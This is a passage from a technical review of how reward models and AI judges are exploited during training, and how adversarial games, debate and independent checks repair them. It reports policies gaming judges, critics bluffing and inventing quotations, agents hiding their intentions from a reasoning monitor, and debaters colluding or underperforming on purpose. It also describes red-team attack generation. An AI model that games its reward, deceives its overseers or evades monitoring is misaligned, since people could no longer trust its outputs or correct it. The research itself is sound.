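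Using a large language model instead of people to label the pairs can go badly wrong. For the attacks on the second reward model, which was built on Llama, people confirmed 83% of the pairs, DeepSeek-R1 confirmed 71%, and Llama 405B confirmed only 24%. The language models faced a stricter test than people did, because they had to prefer the ordinary response in both orders, but that does not explain the gap between the two models. Llama 405B's shared family with the reward model may account for part of it. If so, a developer who chose a labelling model from the judge's own family would leave many of the judge's errors in place.

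*ARES* (2026), by Liang, Ma and colleagues, applies a similar search to safety and repairs the policy as well as the reward model. An uncensored 8-billion-parameter model, the "Safety Mentor", builds each attack from a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic. In one example, a digital forensics expert asks for instructions on making a deepfake to educate a jury. For each prompt, the mentor also writes one harmful response and one safe one, so the responses are labelled as they are generated.

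The reward model fails if it gives the mentor's harmful response a high score. The policy fails if its own response to the prompt is harmful, according to a separate labelling model that rates harm from 0 to 5. Failures are most serious when the policy writes a harmful response and the reward model scores it highly, because ordinary training would then reinforce the harm. An attacker in a zero-sum game learns to avoid these missed harms. Liang and colleagues steer the search back to them by raising the probability of any topic, persona, goal or tactic that has exposed a failure.

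The reward model is repaired first, since a faulty one would mislead the policy. It trains on the pairs it got wrong, mixed with general data and examples of harmless requests that models often refuse. The policy then trains against the repaired reward model. The policy had 1.7 billion parameters and the reward model had 4 billion.

| Training | Safe responses on HarmBench | Harmless XSTest requests refused |
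|---|---|---|
| before the repair | 75% | 7% |
| general safety data, both models | 88% | 9% |
| *ARES* data, policy only | 86% | 9% |
| *ARES* data, both models | 95% | 10% |

The policy-only run used 3,000 prompts and the full repair used 4,000 samples, but the full repair had already reached 91% with 2,000, so repairing the judge seems to help beyond the effect of extra data. Without the examples of harmless requests, the refusal rate on XSTest rose from 10% to 19%, which shows how easily a judge trained on the harms it missed can start flagging harmless requests.

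A second search found failures in 4.3% of attempts, down from 63.5%. The 4.3% covers only attacks built in the same way, and Liang and colleagues say their method isn't designed to stop others, such as GCG's strings of characters. The labelling model's mistakes also limit the search. Three security researchers checked 100 of its verdicts and agreed with every "safe" label and 96% of the "unsafe" ones, but if the model only rarely labels something harmful as "safe", a sample of that size could easily contain no such errors. *ARES* also makes a single pass through search and repair, so it doesn't test what happens when a policy and a judge keep adapting to each other.

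### Changing the instructions instead of the weights

A judge's verdicts also depend on its instructions and on how a program turns its answers into a score. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) revises both while keeping the judge's weights fixed. The policy, Qwen3-4B, learned creative writing and roleplay from the scores of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen judge. Every five steps, a stronger model, GPT-5.4, examined the policy's recent responses and their scores for signs of exploitation and proposed several revisions. A revision could reword a criterion, add a checklist or a penalty for a specific flaw, or change how the parts combine.

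The system tests each proposed scoring change on recent responses before adopting it. The change must correct the cases that prompted it without altering the scores of sound responses. It must also still give different scores to responses to the same prompt, because group-based training learns nothing from equal scores. If no proposal passes, the scoring stays the same. In one writing run, the revision at step 25 tightened three criteria to penalise placeholder text and invented details that only sounded specific.

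The labels here come from GPT-5.4's judgment of what has gone wrong, not from people or exact checks. The researchers measured the result by averaging the ratings of three other models.

| Scoring system | Writing | Roleplay |
|---|---|---|
| none (before training) | 54.9 | 60.9 |
| one fixed set of criteria | 56.3 | 59.9 |
| the final revised version, used from the start | 56.3 | 60.6 |
| revisions to the criteria only | 56.6 | 61.2 |
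| revisions to the whole system | 57.0 | 65.7 |

An audit found known kinds of exploitation in 6.5% of the final policy's writing, compared with 13.8% under fixed criteria and 7.7% before training. Li and colleagues hid the audit's categories from GPT-5.4, although GPT-5.4's own guidance for writing listed some kinds of exploitation, such as invented authorities.

The third row of the table is the most surprising. The final scoring system contained every correction made during training, but a policy trained on it from the start did much worse at roleplay than one trained while the system was being revised. A plausible explanation is that corrections suited to a policy late in training don't help one learn early on. If so, a developer can't run the game once and reuse the final judge to train the next model.

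### How a moving judge can fail

Tan and colleagues warn that a closed loop may amplify the evaluator's errors from round to round. They don't test this, but an invented example shows how it could happen. Suppose the models that vote on labels always accept one style of harmful answer, and 2% of the defender's responses initially have that style. The evaluator learns to accept it, and the defender's training then triples the odds of the style in each round. After four rounds, the share of wrong labels in the evaluator's new data has grown from 2% to 62%, although the voting models are no worse than before. If the original evaluator recognised this style as harmful, retraining has made it a worse judge.

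None of the experiments above shows such growth. The closest result comes from the earlier panel of four judges that included the policy itself, where accuracy eventually fell while the reward kept rising. Since the other three judges were fixed, that result can't be attributed to the judge that was changing.

A retrained judge could forget how to reject old exploits. Once it learns to reject an exploit, the policy mostly stops writing it, so fresh batches contain few or no examples of it. Later updates may then undo the correction, and the policy can return to the exploit if it still writes it occasionally. Yu and colleagues took precautions against the same problem in defenders, but the results above contain no direct test of it in judges. *Cooper*'s judge stayed about 89.7% accurate on a fixed test set throughout training, so it didn't forget how to grade ordinary solutions. However, the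 judge that the policy exploited had scored 89.4% on the same test, so the test can't show whether an old exploit works again. Bukharin and colleagues reduce the risk by keeping every round's adversarial examples and retraining from scratch. Adding too many of these examples made the final policy worse, probably because they were so alike.

The judge could also change too fast for the policy to learn from it. An update that shifts all the scores in a group equally does not harm group-based training, but updates that keep reversing the judge's rankings would, because the policy would unlearn in each round what it learned in the one before. Tan and colleagues similarly worry that training may become unstable if one of the three models improves much faster than the others. Hong and colleagues looked for instability in their judge and found none. The only sign of harm comes from *EvoRS*, where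 the system's roleplay score fell from 65.7 to 63.9 and its writing score from 57.0 to 56.8 when it had to adopt a revision even if none passed the tests.

Updating the judge too slowly may be the more common mistake. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, policies began to exploit fixed judges after 13 to 49 steps. In *TriPlay-RL*, each of the attacker's training phases lasts 200 steps. If the defender's phases are equally long, the defender has ample time to exploit the evaluator before the next update, although the two settings differ too much for a direct comparison.

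Even with well-timed updates, the judge and the policy may settle on a new shared error. Wang, Tian and colleagues argue that repeated repairs can stabilise a blind spot instead of removing it. Updates don't correct errors that the judge shares with its source of labels, so as the updates remove other exploits, these errors become the best remaining way to raise the score. The adversarial search has a similar limitation, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge, because it can't find a response that both reward models wrongly score highly. Many errors may therefore remain even though the search fails after two rounds.

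The evidence for this is indirect. The survey cites work by Wolf and colleagues in which repeatedly updating the reward model reduced overoptimization, but only for some update methods and some choices of which data to keep. It also describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a model detected reward hacking by reading coding agents' reasoning. When the researchers made this monitor's judgments part of the training reward, the agents learned to hide their intentions and kept cheating. The monitor wasn't retrained in response, so the experiment doesn't show whether retraining would have enabled it to detect the hidden cheating.

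Wang, Tian and colleagues recommend anchoring the loop in human preferences or training the judge against a model that attacks it. These remedies address different errors. An attacking model can supply thousands of examples cheaply, but only of mistakes that some available model can detect. Human labels are too expensive to collect for every response, so they are most useful on responses that the judge and its labelling models all accept, where a shared error would go unnoticed.

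## Opponents who can argue before the judge

Retraining a judge requires labels from something more reliable than the judge. Debate avoids this by letting an opponent point out what the judge might miss before it rules. In the attacker–defender games described so far, the attacker writes only to the defender. If a harmful answer fools the judge, the attacker can't object and misses the reward for drawing that answer out. In debate, the opponent reads the answer and writes to the judge. It earns more when the judge rejects the answer, so it gains by exposing answers that would otherwise fool the judge.

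### One round with and without a critic

Kenton and colleagues published some transcripts from their training runs on competition mathematics. In one problem, a boss adds nine numbered letters to a secretary's pile, in order, at various times of the day. Whenever there is time, the secretary types the top letter. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8, and the question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon.

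A policy trained without a critic answered 128. Its solution counted 2⁷ possibilities, because each of letters 1 to 7 may or may not still be on the pile, and assumed that letter 9 then arrives and the secretary types it first. But letter 9 could also have been delivered and typed before lunch, or it could arrive later in the afternoon. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, there are *k* + 2 possible orders, so the correct total is 704. The judge repeated the policy's argument and accepted it, although the judge's summary put letter 9 last and the policy had put it first.

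A critic could have exposed the mistake by pointing to one order that the policy's answer leaves out. Suppose only letter 7 is left at lunch. The secretary might type it before letter 9 arrives, which gives the order 7, 9, but the policy's answer allows only 9, 7. A judge can check this example even if it can't solve the problem.

Another transcript shows a critic doing this in training. The solver had to find the smallest possible product of two quantities that add up to 8, and it answered about 15.86 instead of the correct 15.97. It had worked out that one quantity can't be lower than about 3.62, but wrongly assumed that the quantity can equal 3.62. The critic pointed out that, at that value, an equation that needs three positive solutions has only one real solution. The judge worked through the equation, agreed, and rejected the answer. In a third transcript, the solver was right and the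 critic invented an inconsistency, which the judge checked and dismissed.

### Training a solver and a critic together

In the main experiment, one policy played both solver and critic, with a different prompt for each role. The fixed judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, decided whether the final answer was correct. It received the problem, the solution and the critique, but not the players' private reasoning. The judge evaluated each exchange eight times. If six of the eight votes favoured the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Critiques were limited to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and the penalty for exceeding the limit grew with the number of extra words.

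The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results, except in a comparison run where an exact check replaced the judge.

| Source of the reward | Runs | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| judge, no critic | 3 | 72.6% |
| judge, with critic | 4 | 74.7% |
| exact check | 1 | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge and the exact check. This estimate is rough because the exact check had only one run and the debate runs differed in their word limits and prompts. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

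The results after the peak matter more in practice, because a method that stays near its peak is safer than one that a developer has to stop at the right moment. Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. With a critic, the reward rose less, accuracy stayed near its peak, and the judge's verdicts stayed correlated with the correct ones for much longer.

The solver without a critic learned to write comments in the voice of the judge or of an imaginary critic, doing so about 90% of the time when training was 30% complete and almost always by 60%. It also adopted an authoritative tone and declared problems flawed. The judge's replies shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The solver that faced a critic didn't start imitating the judge, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed.

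Debate slowed training. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two players stable, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. To find out when learning stopped, they matched each player against opponents from slightly earlier and later in training. The solver improved for roughly the first 40% of training and the critic for the first 25%. After that, neither improved consistently, and the players showed no clear sign of cycling through the same strategies.

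They also tried alternatives that needed less compute. Showing the judge two solutions and rewarding the better one led to faster exploitation than scoring one at a time, whereas AdvGame found the opposite with safety judgments. Asking the solver to write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy and made the later decline worse.

### An earlier result with a hidden text

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) tested whether debate training helps the judge reach correct verdicts. The debates were about multiple-choice reading comprehension questions on short stories, taken from the QuALITY dataset. Two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model read the story and argued for different answers, one correct and one wrong. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts, and it saw only the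 parts of the story that the debaters quoted.

The debaters were rewarded according to the judge's confidence in their side, regardless of whether that side was right. Judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points during training. A lone persuader, trained to argue for an assigned answer without an opponent, also became more convincing, but the judge became no more accurate.

The next table averages judge accuracy over all stages of training.

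| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| one lone persuader | 68% |
| a persuader for each answer, judged separately | 72% |
| a persuader for each answer, side by side | 75% |
| a debate | 77% |

Most of the advantage came from the judge hearing the case for both answers. The debaters' replies to each other seem to have contributed little, since verdicts were equally accurate when debates had only opening speeches.

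Training with an opponent changed how the models argued. The final debater quoted 96% more words from the story than the initial one, while the lone persuader quoted 70% fewer, although that decline was barely significant. The debaters' win rates also carried over to an untrained GPT-4o judge, with a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the persuaders. The persuaders had apparently learned more tactics that worked only on the judge they trained with.

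The experiment favours debate because the judge can't see the story, so any honest quotation gives it new information. In the mathematics experiment, the judge saw the whole problem, so the critic could help only by pointing out a mistake.

### Critics that exploit the judge

A critic is rewarded for persuading the judge, whether or not its objection is true, so debate could train two models to manipulate the judge instead of one. This happened in Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, which had no word limits. The critiques grew longer and won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for length. The researchers also reported that accuracy collapsed, and they think this is the default outcome unless something restrains the players. But a 150-word limit may not leave a critic enough room to explain a subtle error.

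Even with the limits, critics used bold type and capitals and claimed to find catastrophic flaws. One prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions. The critic often did so early in training but rarely did later, because it got no reward when the judge accepted an answer. Kenton and colleagues cite another training experiment, on easier problems, in which the critic learned to make spurious objections while the solver's accuracy rose.

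In Kenton and colleagues' runs, the critic lied most when the judge was weakened to give short verdicts without reasoning. It routinely invented quotations from the solution and easily swayed the judge. Giving the solver a rebuttal brought accuracy close to what the normal judge achieved without one, although the solver also used its rebuttals to write in capitals and make accusations. Rebuttals brought no benefit with the normal judge.

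The researchers can tolerate a dishonest critic because they keep only the solver's first answer after training. False objections matter to them only if they change which answers earn a reward. A simplified calculation shows when that happens. Suppose that the judge, left alone, would accept both a correct answer and a wrong one. The critic finds the error in the wrong answer with probability *f* and bluffs when it finds nothing. A true objection convinces the judge with probability *t*, and a bluff with probability *b*. The judge then accepts the correct answer more often than the wrong one by

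f × (t − b).

If the critic finds 80% of errors, and its true objections succeed 75% of the time and its bluffs 20%, the judge accepts right answers 44 percentage points more often than wrong ones. Without a critic, the difference would be zero. It is also zero if true objections and bluffs both succeed 90% of the time, so the solver gains nothing by being right. This last case fits the collapse in the runs without word limits.

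The critic's incentive therefore protects the judge as long as the critic can see the error and the judge recognises real errors more readily than invented ones. The critic doesn't have to be honest. In one test with the weakened judge, Kenton and colleagues instructed both players to mislead it. The critic kept inventing arithmetic errors that the judge believed, but the solver learned to ignore the instruction to mislead and reached about the same peak accuracy as in ordinary debate.

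### Testing the two conditions

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared two ways of judging a strong model's solutions to programming problems or visual logic puzzles, without training any of the models. In one, a copy of the strong model agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged. In the other, the judge heard only the solver's defence of its answer.

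The critic helped in three of the five model pairings. In those three, it raised the judge's F1 score, averaged over correct and incorrect solutions, by 7 to 16 points, and lowered the share of incorrect solutions the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. In these pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge nearly always checked the critic's claims.

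In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge and had no measurable effect on the score. The judges also checked less when they had a critic. In a sample of correct verdicts by gpt-oss-20b, the judge verified the solution itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. It tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Both conditions failed together in these pairings, so the experiment can't show how much each one matters. These critics were also free to agree and weren't trained to win. They mostly erred by approving wrong answers, so the results reveal little about how judges handle a critic that has learned to mislead them.

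A separate experiment by Kenton and colleagues suggests that the second condition can be harder to meet. They froze the solver and trained only the critic, using the correct answers. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when it was rewarded for doing so correctly, but it improved only slowly when it was rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge was too inconsistent to learn from or changed its verdicts too rarely.

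It is less clear whether the critic has to keep learning. The research group Arcadia Alignment studied this in 2026 using best-of-*n* sampling, which takes less compute, as a stand-in for training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote many solutions to each problem and many critiques of each solution, and a weaker Qwen model judged them. On programming problems, picking the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy, and adding a critique reversed the decline. Picking the most damaging critique instead of an ordinary one made almost no further difference.

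Kenton and colleagues reached a different conclusion in their training experiments. In preliminary runs, a frozen critic was no better than no critic, so they consider it essential to train the critic alongside the solver. The two findings may be compatible, because best-of-*n* can only pick from solutions the original model already writes, whereas a solver in training can develop new behaviors that a frozen critic fails to catch. Arcadia Alignment's main comparison covered only 28 problems, and the group doesn't regard its result as conclusive.

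None of these experiments used a safety judge. In a safety game, a critic could quote working instructions from a cautiously worded answer, which might help judges that are misled by tone. Judges would have more trouble deciding whether dangerous-sounding instructions would work, because they may lack the expertise to tell a true objection from a false one. Kenton and colleagues similarly expect persuasive but wrong arguments to be harder to detect on subjective tasks than in mathematics.

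### Errors that neither side can find

Sometimes the opponent knows that an argument is wrong but can't find the mistake. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a very large number that is the product of two primes. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime, but no known efficient method finds its factors. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and claims for each range that it contains no factor. The honest opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which, so it will probably challenge a true one and lose. This is called an obfuscated argument, and it defeats earlier forms of debate that repeatedly break a question into smaller ones.

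In prover-estimator debate, the opponent doesn't have to find the mistake. The prover breaks its argument into smaller claims, and its opponent, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. Suppose one of ten claims is false and neither player knows which, so the estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover will most likely pick a true claim, where the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover hides the mistake the same way in the next round, the error shrinks to about 0.01. The prover's reward is proportional to the error, so it gains very little by hiding the mistake.

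Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can hold its own against a dishonest prover with comparable computing effort, as long as each step splits the argument into only a few claims. An honest prover can also win, but only if its argument is stable. Stability means that if each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing, where ρ is a modest number. If two-thirds of studies support a drug, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. In a proof where all 100 steps have to hold, ρ is 100, because one error anywhere ruins it. The protocol may reject such a proof even when it is correct. (The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which invalidated its main theorem, and a version from July 2026 corrects this.)

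The guaranteed reward for honesty can be very small. With *d* levels of smaller claims, an honest prover earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average. For ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1/256, or about 0.004, while one round can be worth up to 1. Noise in real training could easily hide a difference that small. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models with this protocol on long reasoning tasks and report that the incentives went wrong even though the rewards followed the theory.

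The theorem also assumes that human judgment settles the smallest claims correctly. The opponent no longer has to locate the error, but the judge still has to be right about the claim the debate ends on.

Training also has to keep the two players opposed. Kenton and colleagues warn that models that are already misaligned could collude to fool the judge, so they propose starting debate training before models are likely to collude. Brown, Kirch and colleagues have tried to build debaters that deliberately perform badly on certain topics, which would leave errors on those topics unchallenged. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater that always tells the truth can still pursue another aim by choosing among true arguments to influence what else the judge learns, while the verdict stays correct.

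## Testing the trained models with a different judge

A critic can help a judge reach better verdicts, but the rewards still depend on that judge. Developers need a measurement independent of that judge to find out whether training improved the players. A defender's win rate rises when the defender becomes safer, but also when the attacker gets weaker or the judge misses more harm. The win rate can also stay steady while the players and the judge change.

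### Two pass rates for the same outputs

The basic check scores the same outputs twice. J is the share that the training judge passes, and G is the share that a trusted check passes. If the judge only decides whether the defender's responses are safe, then

J = G + missed harms − false alarms,

with both kinds of error counted as shares of all responses. Suppose that early in training the judge misses harm in 2% of responses and raises false alarms on 4%. If G is 82%, J is 80%. Later the judge misses harm in 12% and raises false alarms on 2%. J is still 80%, but G has fallen to 70%.

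The two kinds of error cancel in this formula, so J and G can be equal even when the judge is often wrong. Developers should therefore count each kind separately.

In a game, G also falls when the attacker improves, even if the defender hasn't changed. Comparing J with G on current play tests the judge, but testing the defender requires a fixed set of prompts or, as in cross-play, an opponent from another run.

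### Judges compared with an exact check

In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked both rates for computer-use agents, models that operate ordinary software by clicking and typing. They trained one policy at a time, without an opponent, on tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark in which a program uses fixed rules to decide whether the agent completed the task. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B for 75 steps with each of four rewards: this program's verdict and the verdicts of three judge models. The table averages results over three kinds of task and gives changes and gaps in percentage points.

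| Source of the reward | Rise in J | Rise in G | J − G at start | J − G at end | Success on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| exact check | 16.0 | 16.0 | 0 | 0 | 30.2% |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | +8.2 | +12.4 | 31.6% |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | −7.4 | +17.7 | 25.1% |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | −16.9 | −13.9 | 25.6% |

CUAJudge's pass rate rose by 30.1 points, but the exact check confirmed only 5.1 of them. A developer who saw only J would have chosen CUAJudge, although the policies trained with it did worst on held-out tasks. Comparing CUAJudge with the exact check before training would not have revealed this problem, because CUAJudge started out stricter and became more lenient only as the policy changed. OS-Themis had the smallest unconfirmed rise, 2.9 points, but the policies trained with it learned little, so a small gap between J and G is useful only if G also rises.

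CUAJudge looks at many screenshots at once, while SeekJudge first writes a text summary of each step and then examines one screenshot at a time. In a separate test, Wan and colleagues always gave CUAJudge the decisive screenshot, and its precision fell from 56% to 45% when they added others from the same attempt. Longer attempts may therefore be easier to pass off as successes.

The exact check also makes mistakes. On about 1,000 attempts from another benchmark, rules of this kind disagreed with a Codex judge 71 times. A person who didn't know which verdict came from the judge agreed with it in 48 of those cases. So some of the rise that the exact check didn't confirm may have been real.

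SeekJudge also had an advantage over the other two judges because Wan and colleagues fitted the last step of its scoring to about 1,000 attempts labelled by the exact check, which partly trained it to agree with G. They repeated the training without those labels, using another policy and one kind of task. That policy still succeeded more often on held-out tasks than one trained on the exact check (36.5% against 30.4%), but this test did not measure the gap.

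### Checking a safety judge before and during training

For safety tasks, G has to come from people or, as a cheaper substitute, from other judge models. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) uses both in a procedure for validating judges that return probabilities. Its experiments also train one policy without an opponent. The main judge is Jev, a commercial model that estimates the probability that a response is harmful.

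Before training, the researchers used 100 labelled responses to find the lowest confidence level at which the judge model Jev's verdicts were at least 95% accurate, which was 0.93. They tested Jev on other responses with human labels. It confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses (11%) and never confidently flagged a harmless one, so its confident errors all favoured the policy. Raising the threshold to 0.99 reduced the misses to 1.9% of the harmful responses, but a developer using a stronger judge for verdicts below that threshold would have had to send it 63% of all responses. When the vendor released a new version of Jev, rescoring all 4,324 test items cost 14 cents in judge fees.

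During training, Lee and colleagues tracked passed harm, the share of responses to harmful prompts that Jev confidently passed but a reference judge, Qwen3Guard, labeled harmful. When Jev's probability served as the reward, passed harm fell in all 11 runs. When they reduced that probability to a pass or a fail, passed harm rose from 2.4% to 3.9% in one run and from 2.0% to 3.7% in another. In both runs, the attack success rate on HarmBench still fell from 28.7% to about 16.5%, so the problem would not have shown up on that benchmark alone. Jev's accuracy before training was the same for both kinds of reward, so it couldn't have predicted the difference.

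The choice of reference judge can change the conclusion. In two runs with WildGuard as the reward, passed harm barely changed according to Qwen3Guard. According to gpt-oss-120b, another reference judge, it rose from 0.95% to 2.01% in one run and by less in the other. Most of the responses behind this rise opened with a refusal and then gave what the prompt had asked for. Qwen3Guard labeled only 18 of 310 such responses unsafe. No one checked these responses by hand, so the finding of a rise depends on gpt-oss-120b's verdicts.

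Qwen3Guard was too strict on the responses that people checked. Two annotators labelled 200 responses from late in training with Jev. Among 60 that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged, 13.3% were harmful according to the final labels. Across the whole audit, Jev had confidently passed 10 responses that were labelled harmful. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 are stronger models, but each caught only one of the 10, so they could not replace the annotators. These 10 were borderline cases, however. The two annotators never both called one of them harmful, and their overall agreement was low, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.21.

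Validation can also mislead when developers test a judge on the examples they used to tune it. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes tuning a judge that rates code quality from 1 to 5. Its scores exactly matched those of senior engineers on 80% of the 15 code directories used for tuning, but on only 51.9% of all 54 directories. If the judge still matched on 12 of the first 15, it matched on only 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

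Wahi attributes the drop to overfitting, but the source of the labels changed too. Engineers scored only the first 15 directories, and a model calibrated to their scores labelled the rest. Some of the mismatches may therefore be that model's errors.

### Which judges trained and tested the main systems

The next table compares the judges that set the rewards in three attacker–defender systems with the judges that scored the trained models.

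| System | What the test measured | Judge in training | Judge in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | defender on fixed benchmarks | WildGuard | WildGuard |
| Self-RedTeam | defender against PAIR and AutoDAN | WildGuard | HarmBench classifier |
| Self-RedTeam | defender against X-Teaming | WildGuard | GPT-4o |
| Self-RedTeam, alternative version | defender on fixed benchmarks | Qwen3Guard | WildGuard |
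| AdvGame | defender on safety benchmarks | Qwen2.5-32B or Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-4o |
| AdvGame | attacker | Qwen2.5-32B or Llama-3.3-70B | HarmBench's default judge |
| TriPlay-RL | attacker | evaluator retrained during the game | GPT-5.2 |

Self-RedTeam's benchmark results are the most open to doubt, because the same model set the rewards and scored the tests. Liu and colleagues argue that the gains are real because a defender trained with Qwen3Guard also did well when WildGuard scored it. Its attack success rate on WildJailbreak was 44.1%, compared with 48.9% for the defender trained with WildGuard. If the WildGuard-trained defender had mainly exploited errors peculiar to WildGuard, its rate should have been the lower one. However, this comparison can't reveal errors that both judges make. Both may, for example, misjudge the harmful answers that open with a refusal.

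They also say that four of the benchmarks, including DAN, rely on predefined labels rather than a safety classifier. Those labels show whether a prompt is harmful, but the responses still have to be judged for harm, and the paper's appendix describes using a classifier to do that.

The tests with other judges are more convincing. The HarmBench classifier complements WildGuard well because adding a refusal sentence hardly ever changed its verdict in Gao's experiment. With that classifier as the judge, AutoDAN's success rate against the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 55.5% to 33.6%. With GPT-4o as the judge, X-Teaming's success rate fell only from 88% to 80%. The drop may be smaller because X-Teaming spreads a request over several turns.

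Paulus and colleagues independently tested the 7-billion-parameter Self-RedTeam model on much the same attacks, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) before and after Self-RedTeam's training.

| Attacks | Scored with WildGuard | Scored with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 27.8% → 16.1% | 31.6% → 16.8% |
| WildJailbreak | 86.4% → 48.9% | 69.6% → 41.1% |
| WildGuardTest | 30.3% → 17.9% | 38.6% → 22.0% |
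| DAN | 39.0% → 22.2% | 36.3% → 36.3% |

On the first three sets, training cut the ASR by 41% to 47% under either judge, which is good evidence that most of the improvement doesn't depend on WildGuard. On DAN, the improvement disappears, though the two identical figures could be a misprint. Paulus and colleagues also changed the instructions to score harm instead of refusal, so the judge isn't the only difference.

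AdvGame rightly tested its defender with a new judge, GPT-4o, because the training curves had made the worse kind of judge look better. But GPT-4o and the training judges are all general models that follow written instructions, so a cautious tone or a fictional frame could mislead all of them. The attacker's test allowed ten prompts per request and counted a success if the judge flagged any response, so the attack success rate needs to be corrected for the judge's precision.

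Tan and colleagues tested TriPlay-RL's attacker with GPT-5.2 as the judge, which by their account played no part in the training rewards. With this judge, the largest attacker's success rate against Qwen3-8B rose from 21.8% to 67.8%, so the attacker hadn't merely learned to exploit its own evaluator. Any false alarms that GPT-5.2 shares with the safety models whose votes trained the evaluator would still inflate the result.

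The clearest outside evidence for *CHASE* is the comparison of its judge with human ratings on 100 pairs. This comparison avoids the errors that models share, but it is small and tests the judge rather than the trained players.

### The cost of checking with people

The number of labels needed to estimate an error rate *p* to within a margin *m*, with 95% confidence, is about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m².

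Estimating an error rate of 20% with a margin of five percentage points requires 246 labels. With 100 labels, the margin would be about eight points.

Suppose a reviewer takes three minutes per exchange and costs $40 an hour. Having two reviewers label each of 246 exchanges would then take about 25 hours of their time and cost just under $1,000. A game needs two samples of this size, one of exchanges where the judge called the response safe and one where it called the response harmful, because the errors in each favour different players. This doubles the cost to about $2,000. Self-RedTeam trains for 200 steps, which takes two to four hours on four GPUs. Checking the judge's verdicts every 50 steps would take nearly 200 hours of reviewers' time and cost about $8,000.

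The formula assumes that the exchanges are independent. Eight responses to the same prompt are not independent, so the sample should contain only one response per prompt. More labels also won't help if the reviewers don't share a definition of harm. When reviewers agree as little as they did in Lee and colleagues' audit, clearer guidelines would be a better use of the money.

Measuring rare errors takes much larger samples. If reviewers find no errors in 246 exchanges, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. Estimating a rate of 2% to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 exchanges. Developers can reduce the number of labels they need by sampling more heavily where judges disagree and then weighting each group by how common it is, as Lee and colleagues did. Reviewers must still label some responses that every judge passed.

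The sample has to come from recent outputs of both the attacker and the defender. An old defender's responses won't contain the styles that the current defender has learned, and the original seed prompts leave out the disguises that the attacker now uses. But recent exchanges omit the prompts that the attacker has abandoned, so reviewers should also label the current defender's new answers to attacks saved from earlier in the run.
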